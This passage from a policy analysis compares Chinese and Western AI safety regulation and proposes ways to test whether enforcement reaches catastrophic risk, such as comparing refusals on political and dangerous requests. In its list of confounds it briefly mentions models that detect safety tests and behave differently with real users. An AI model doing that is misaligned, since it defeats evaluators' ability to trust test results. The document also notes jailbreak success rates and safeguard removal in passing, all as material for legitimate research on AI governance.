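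Z.ai's plan had weaknesses. The company fixed the length of the delay before it had the test results, and it did not say whether the tests would cover versions altered to remove the safeguards, which people can make cheaply without retraining the model.

It is unclear whether Chinese guidance motivated Z.ai. In July its co-founder Tang Jie had announced plans to commit about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) to understanding how AI models work internally. In a letter to staff, Tang mentioned that safety concerns had delayed the release of leading frontier models elsewhere. Z.ai had also just raised around $4 billion from investors, so it could afford more safety work and had more to lose from a scandal. Inferential Gap suggests that concern about legal and reputational risk probably contributed too, and compares the risk with the crackdown on Didi and other technology companies. That would fit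 the argument that Chinese companies fear official discretion, but it is the newsletter's guess about Z.ai's reasons.

Chinese safety research is growing as well. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But the research groups are concentrated in universities, and their papers do not show that companies use the methods.

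### Why the gap exaggerates the effect of law

Suppose a law makes every developer it covers run four extra tests per model. Without the law, Western developers would have run six tests and Chinese developers two. If the law covers only the Western developers, they will run ten tests and the Chinese developers two. An observer may attribute the whole difference of eight tests to the law, which is twice its real effect.

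Western developers started from a higher baseline. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the AI Act's frontier duties began in August 2025 and SB 53's in January 2026. The Seoul commitments also allow a comparison without binding law on either side. By the February 2025 deadline, three Western signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks, but Z.ai, a Chinese signatory, had not published one.

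Pressure from staff and the public may explain some of that earlier difference. Inferential Gap argues that an American developer with a poor safety record can face campaigns by civil society groups and have trouble hiring, while Chinese developers face little of either. Chinese researchers may also see less reason to worry. In one survey, 83% of people in China agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in the United States.

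Differences in capability also make the law look more effective than it is, because developers of stronger models have more dangerous abilities to test for. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But capability cannot explain the whole difference in safety measures. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models on hacking and biology. American developers were already publishing dangerous-capability tests for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while Chinese developers had still published very little when their models reached a similar level.

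Safety work uses computing power that Chinese developers would rather use to catch up. OpenAI has said one of its safety systems accounts for up to 16% of the computing power used in some launches. The shortage of computing power in China exaggerates the law's effect, because a company with fewer resources might do less under any rules. But Graylin (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, calls the shortage a "managed condition rather than a crisis", and Alibaba and ByteDance have the resources to run and publish basic tests.

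A developer that publishes its weights cannot make users keep its filters. If outsiders test downloaded weights against an American model running behind its developer's filters, they will find a large gap in safety even if both developers worked equally hard on it. That gap reflects a real difference in danger to the public, but it may overstate the difference in effort. Open weights also make it easier for outsiders to find and publicise weaknesses. Some Chinese flagship models are closed, however. Alibaba has not published the weights of its top Qwen models since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place*, so open release does not excuse Alibaba's lack of a framework.

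SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, while Chinese companies submit their filing assessments to officials in confidence. Any count of public documents will therefore favour Western developers, even if both groups do the same safety work. Hidden tests would affect the results of SaferAI and Far.ai less, because both organisations tested the models themselves. The police inspections in China also make widespread hidden work on catastrophic risk unlikely.

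### Why the gap may also hide some of the effect

Some Chinese developers may already be subject to Western law. If the law in the earlier example also covered Chinese developers, an observer would count ten tests against six. The gap of four would be the same as before the law, so the comparison would not show the law's effect.

This probably matters more for the AI Act than for SB 53. As of May 2026, no known Chinese model had passed California's compute threshold, and it was unclear which had passed the lower European one. That month, Inferential Gap predicted that several Chinese companies would rush to comply before enforcement began in August. Z.ai announced its staged release 12 days after the Commission gained its powers, but it cited the model's hacking ability as the reason, and there is no public evidence that the Act influenced the decision.

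Western safety practices can also spread to Chinese developers without any legal duty. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a researcher at a Chinese laboratory said the team took some of its safety cues from Western institutions such as METR. If Western laws lead to better tests and Chinese developers voluntarily copy those tests, both groups improve, and the gap between them understates what the laws achieved.

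Anticipation of regulation has a similar effect. European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act when the first Western frameworks appeared. If companies wrote them partly to prepare for regulation, some of the apparent baseline was an early effect of law. This is more plausible for frameworks published in 2025 than for Anthropic's in 2023, when nobody knew what the final Act would require.

Adjusting for every difference between the two groups would therefore be a mistake, because some differences can result from the law itself. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai's speed leaves little time for safety tests, and a law that required thorough testing before release would force it to slow down. Comparing only companies that release at the same speed would then remove part of the law's effect from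 the comparison. The same applies to open release, which a strict regulator might forbid for the most dangerous models.

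## What evidence could settle the question?

The lack of any publicly known sanction over catastrophic risk in China is consistent with either total neglect or perfect deterrence. Critics of the Framework take it as a sign of neglect, but developers may fear officials so much that none has done anything to warrant a sanction.

The invented company from the earlier example, which runs its safety tests only if the chance of a launch delay exceeds about 8.3%, shows how little a count of sanctions reveals. Suppose that companies just like it launch 20 models a year:

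| Chance that officials delay a launch without tests | Launches without tests | Expected delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Officials punish most often when their threat is slightly too weak to deter companies. Even at 5%, there is a 36% chance that a year passes without a delay. Real companies have different costs, so officials with a strong threat would still catch an occasional offender. Nobody can work out a threat's strength from the number of sanctions alone.

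Political scientists have faced the same problem. Congress rarely held oversight hearings about American agencies, which some people took as evidence that the agencies had escaped its control. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, dispute that reading, since Congress has little reason to hold hearings about an agency that already does what Congress wants. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, looks instead at how agencies behave, and finds that hearings have a sizeable effect because they carry an implicit threat of legislation.

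Researchers can likewise study what developers do. Good conduct alone is not enough evidence, because the rule may have required little, as Downs and colleagues argue about treaties. A useful test must compare cases in which the pressure differs. Researchers can also look for checks by officials. Deterrence removes the need for punishment, but officials still have to check, because developers will stop fearing inspections that never come. A working system should therefore leave traces, such as questions from officials or requests for test results.

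### What other regulated fields suggest

Researchers have compared voluntary and mandatory rules most thoroughly in environmental policy. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies*, a review of the management literature by Aragon-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, concludes that mandatory rules typically improve companies' environmental performance a lot, while voluntary programmes alone are unlikely to.

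The review's main example is ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management that more than 300,000 firms had adopted by 2018. Most studies found that certified facilities polluted about as much as uncertified ones, or more. Early adopters did cut emissions, but the review links this to their earlier environmental records rather than to the standard. Similarly, the Chinese developers that follow the Framework may be the ones that were already careful.

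These results seem to favour the critics, but a company can usually ignore ISO 14001 without officials delaying its products. The Framework may be closer to a threat of regulation. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that the threat of regulation reduced emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments had little effect. Coglianese and Nash's *Motivating without Mandates* similarly finds that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on community pressure and regulatory threats, although the measured effects are generally small.

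Binding rules do not always work either. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and the results were inconsistent. Enforcement is often weak. In 2008, the median fine imposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency for environmental violations was $2,300, according to Aragon-Correa and colleagues.

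Even odds are therefore a reasonable starting point for the dispute about China. Guidance usually does little alone but can do more when companies fear what comes next, and the two sides disagree about whether developers fear this in the case of catastrophic risk. The size of the environmental effects is a poor guide, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions much more easily than a model's danger.

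### Ask the same model about politics and pathogens

Both sides expect filing to make a model refuse more political requests, but they disagree about whether it also makes the model refuse more dangerous ones, such as requests about pathogens and malware. Refusals of dangerous requests should rise if officials also press developers on catastrophic risk, and hardly change if officials check only content. To test this, a researcher needs versions of the same model from before and after filing, and political and dangerous requests of similar severity.

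Existing studies cover parts of this design. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the August 2023 rules on generative AI, refused 10% of them when asked in Chinese. The later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. Regulation may explain the increase, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's low rate may also be due to its academic origins.

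Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests. But the study compared only eight models, so chance could easily produce such a result. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the country labels, about a quarter of the possible arrangements gave a difference at least as large. Without two of the American models, the difference was −0.9 points.

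Liu and colleagues got a clearer result by changing only the place names in a request. Chinese models refused 86% of political requests set in China and 24% of otherwise identical requests set in a foreign country. A researcher could do the same with dangerous requests, such as asking for help with an attack on a power grid in Shanghai and then on one in Toronto. A much higher refusal rate for Chinese targets would suggest that developers had responded to Chinese officials' concerns, though perhaps about national security rather than catastrophic risk in general.

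American models are an imperfect control group because they refused 23% of the political requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta's Oversight Board found American models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, gives a baseline for how the model handles dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own servers rather than testing Z.ai's service. The filing requirement applies to the service, so CAISI could have missed any filters that Z.ai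 added there to satisfy officials.

NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, measured both kinds of behaviour in its 2025 tests of DeepSeek. It found that the company's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Repeating such tests on a hosted service before and after filing would come close to the ideal design.

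Several things could still spoil the result:

- **Language.** Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models dodged 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A count of refusals would miss this. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.
- **Test detection.** A model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users, a problem that The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes.
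- **Early preparation.** A developer may train its model for the filing test from the start, in which case nothing changes at filing even though the rule has a strong effect.

### Watch what happens when guidance becomes mandatory

China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents could provide a cleaner comparison. The Framework already warns about agents with excessive permissions. If the standard makes limits on permissions compulsory, researchers can compare how developers' practice on permissions changes with how their practice changes over the same period on a Framework item that stays voluntary.

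Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of developers that limit permissions rises from 30% to 80% when the standard takes effect. Over the same period, the share that follow a voluntary practice rises from 30% to 45%. Subtracting this 15-point general trend from the 50-point rise leaves 35 points that the legal duty may explain.

Critics expect a jump of this kind. Defenders expect a small one, because developers should already have followed the guidance. The starting level also matters. If 90% of developers limited permissions before the standard, no change afterwards would support the defenders, unless developers had other reasons to limit them. If only 10% did so before and after, neither the guidance nor the law had much bite.

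A researcher would need dated evidence of what developers did, such as product settings, technical documents or repeated tests of their agents. The baseline should predate July 2026, when the authorities approved the project, because Aragon-Correa and colleagues found that managers often prepare for future rules. Officials may also make an item mandatory because most companies already do it.

The 33/50 programme shows how overlapping rules can make a voluntary programme's effect hard to isolate. From 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. According to Resources, the binding Montreal Protocol clearly drove some of the cuts. The programme also measured cuts against 1988 levels, so companies could count reductions made before it began, as Russia could under the Kyoto Protocol.

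Researchers can try the method before the agent standard arrives, because China has already turned its guidance on labelling AI content into mandatory rules. Archived outputs could show when developers began to comply. This would reveal whether legal force matters in China, but not whether officials care about catastrophic risk.

### Compare developers around the Western deadlines

The EU and California introduced their rules in stages. If a legal duty alone changes conduct, covered developers should have improved relative to others when the duties began, in August 2025 in the EU and January 2026 in California. If developers respond mainly to enforcement, the larger change in Europe should have come in August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. If the laws only required what developers already did, conduct should not have changed much at any of these dates.

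The best comparison would be between similar companies on either side of a threshold, such as California's $500 million in revenue, but there are few such companies. Chinese developers with no European customers could be another control group, though they differ from Western developers in many ways.

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to track. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers scores that outsiders can compare with later versions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and the companies' own accounts of what they changed. These accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. This gives no sign that the law's duty to justify changes made them easier to find, but Zhu says the sample is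 too small for a causal claim.

A broader search found little visible reaction to the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examined millions of records on Hugging Face up to a month after the Commission gained its powers. Only about 1,500 mentioned the Act, and statements about compliance were mostly about who was responsible rather than how anyone complied. But most people who post there are not frontier developers, and a company can comply without mentioning the law.

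Other events make the 2026 dates hard to interpret. Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems less than three weeks before the Commission's powers began, and six American companies signed the White House accord in September. Any improvement in test security that autumn could be due to the breach, the Commission's powers or the accord. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect practice. Comparisons of national policies cannot show this effect if they assess what policies provide on paper and leave out enforcement and results, as the one by Prabhakar and colleagues does.

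### Find out why officials delay or correct a model

The CAC's files would be the most direct evidence. For each filing, a researcher would want the dates of submission and acceptance, any questions or correction orders, and the reasons for them. Critics expect almost all of the reasons to concern content, data or missing paperwork, while defenders expect a noticeable share to concern dangerous capabilities, especially for frontier models.

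Refusals over dangerous capabilities could be rare even if officials took those capabilities seriously, because deterrence may leave no record. The questions officials ask developers are therefore more useful evidence than refusals. If officials routinely asked for biological test results and every developer supplied good ones, the files would contain many requests and no punishments. Files without such requests would be strong evidence that officials were neglecting dangerous capabilities.

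The CAC does not publish these files, but its campaign reports give some examples of corrections. Pan and Xu quote a 2025 report that the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and that 360 and another company improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. A researcher could sort these examples by subject, but the CAC chooses which ones to publish. Officials may also give a vague reason for a delay, or a company may withdraw a filing before officials refuse it.

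*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records the absence of a type of rule as data when a search confirms that a country has none. A database of Chinese enforcement should likewise separate cases in which officials asked nothing about dangerous capabilities from cases in which nobody knows what they asked.

### Ask the people who launch the models

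Interviews with compliance staff could explain decisions that leave no public trace. Interviewers should ask which documents were on the checklist at the last three launches, which tests delayed a release, and who could have stopped it. They should avoid asking whether the Framework matters, since most employees would feel obliged to say yes.

Interviewers could ask staff at Chinese AI developers which documents have changed a launch. If the Framework's defenders are right, some staff should be able to name a launch that changed because of its pages on weapons or loss of control. Critics expect them to name the filing standard and its question bank instead. Interviewers could ask Western staff the same questions about SB 53 and the Code of Practice, to see whether binding texts affect launch decisions more often.

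Interviews would need to cover several departments. Aragon-Correa and colleagues report that legal and marketing departments had different effects on whether a company took part in environmental programmes. A lawyer may describe a text as essential even though the engineers have never read it. Chinese employees may also fear talking to a foreign researcher, and those who agree may be unusually critical or loyal. Internal checklists and emails would be more reliable, but companies have little reason to share them.

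### Follow one developer across markets

A developer such as Alibaba or Z.ai may offer a model through a Chinese service, a foreign service and downloadable weights. Comparing one developer's versions avoids many of the differences between companies. If Chinese officials press the developer on catastrophic risk, its Chinese service should refuse more dangerous requests than its foreign one. If they care only about content, the two services should differ mainly in their answers on politics. If the AI Act changes developers' behavior, they should test more thoroughly before a European launch than before one in a market without such a law.

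The comparison could fail because safety measures built into a model apply wherever it is sold. According to Schwab and colleagues, some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Others argue that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so separate versions would cost too much and the Code becomes a global baseline. In that case, a strict rule in one market could raise standards everywhere and leave no difference to measure.

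Chinese censorship already travels this way to some extent. CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, cites a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when researchers ran the weights on their own machines. Environmental research is mixed. Aragon-Correa and colleagues cite some multinationals that apply the same standards everywhere because it is easier, and others whose performance varies with local law. They also cite a finding that multinationals which communicated more about their environmental programmes made less real progress. Researchers should therefore test the models as well as compare the documents.

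### How much should one result change anyone's mind?

A single test would rarely settle the dispute, but it can shift the odds. The calculation is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if enforcement reaches only content ÷ chance of the result if it also reaches catastrophic risk)

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader starts out thinking it equally likely that enforcement reaches only content and that it also reaches catastrophic risk. A researcher then finds that filing makes a model refuse more political requests but not more dangerous ones. If this result has a 60% chance under the content-only view and a 20% chance under the other, it raises the odds of the content-only view from even to three to one, a probability of 75%.

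This assumes that the researcher would have published the opposite result too. Suppose instead that a team tests several models and publishes only one that fits the content-only view. Readers then learn only that at least one model fitted:

| Models tested | Chance of at least one fit if only content | Chance if also catastrophic risk | New odds for content only | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
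| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |

With ten attempts, the published result provides almost no evidence. If the team published all ten, six fits would put the odds at about 46 to 1 for the content-only view, while two would put them at about 28 to 1 against it. These odds assume the ten results are independent, so they would overstate the evidence if several models came from the same developer.

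Selection can also happen within one study. Liu and colleagues reported both the 18.4-point difference and its disappearance without two American models, but a less careful team could have published only the result it preferred. Companies also report selectively. Zhu found that in their accounts they failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a safety commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Researchers can reduce selection in their own work by publishing their list of models, questions and exclusions before they begin.

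### Which tests should come first?

The most informative tests tend to be the hardest for an outsider to run. In the table, 1 marks the easiest or most informative test.

| Test | Feasibility | Information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and dangerous requests | 1 | 4 | Few models, and a version from before filing is hard to get |
| Western deadlines | 2 | 5 | Other events at the same time |
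| One developer across markets | 3 | 6 | The same safeguards may apply everywhere |
| Interviews with compliance staff | 4 | 3 | Fear and loyalty |
| Guidance that becomes mandatory | 5 | 2 | The agent standard is unfinished |
| Reasons for filing delays and corrections | 6 | 1 | The CAC does not publish them |

The filing records would be the most informative evidence because they would show directly what officials check. The agent standard would be the second most informative because the legal force would change while the developers and officials stayed the same. The Western deadlines are better evidence on whether binding law works than on the argument about Chinese discretion.

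An outside researcher could start with the political and dangerous requests and use the same ones to compare a developer's services across markets. The most urgent task is to record how Chinese agents behave now, as a baseline for the agent standard. That baseline is already being lost, because developers have known since July 2026 that mandatory rules are coming and can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time.
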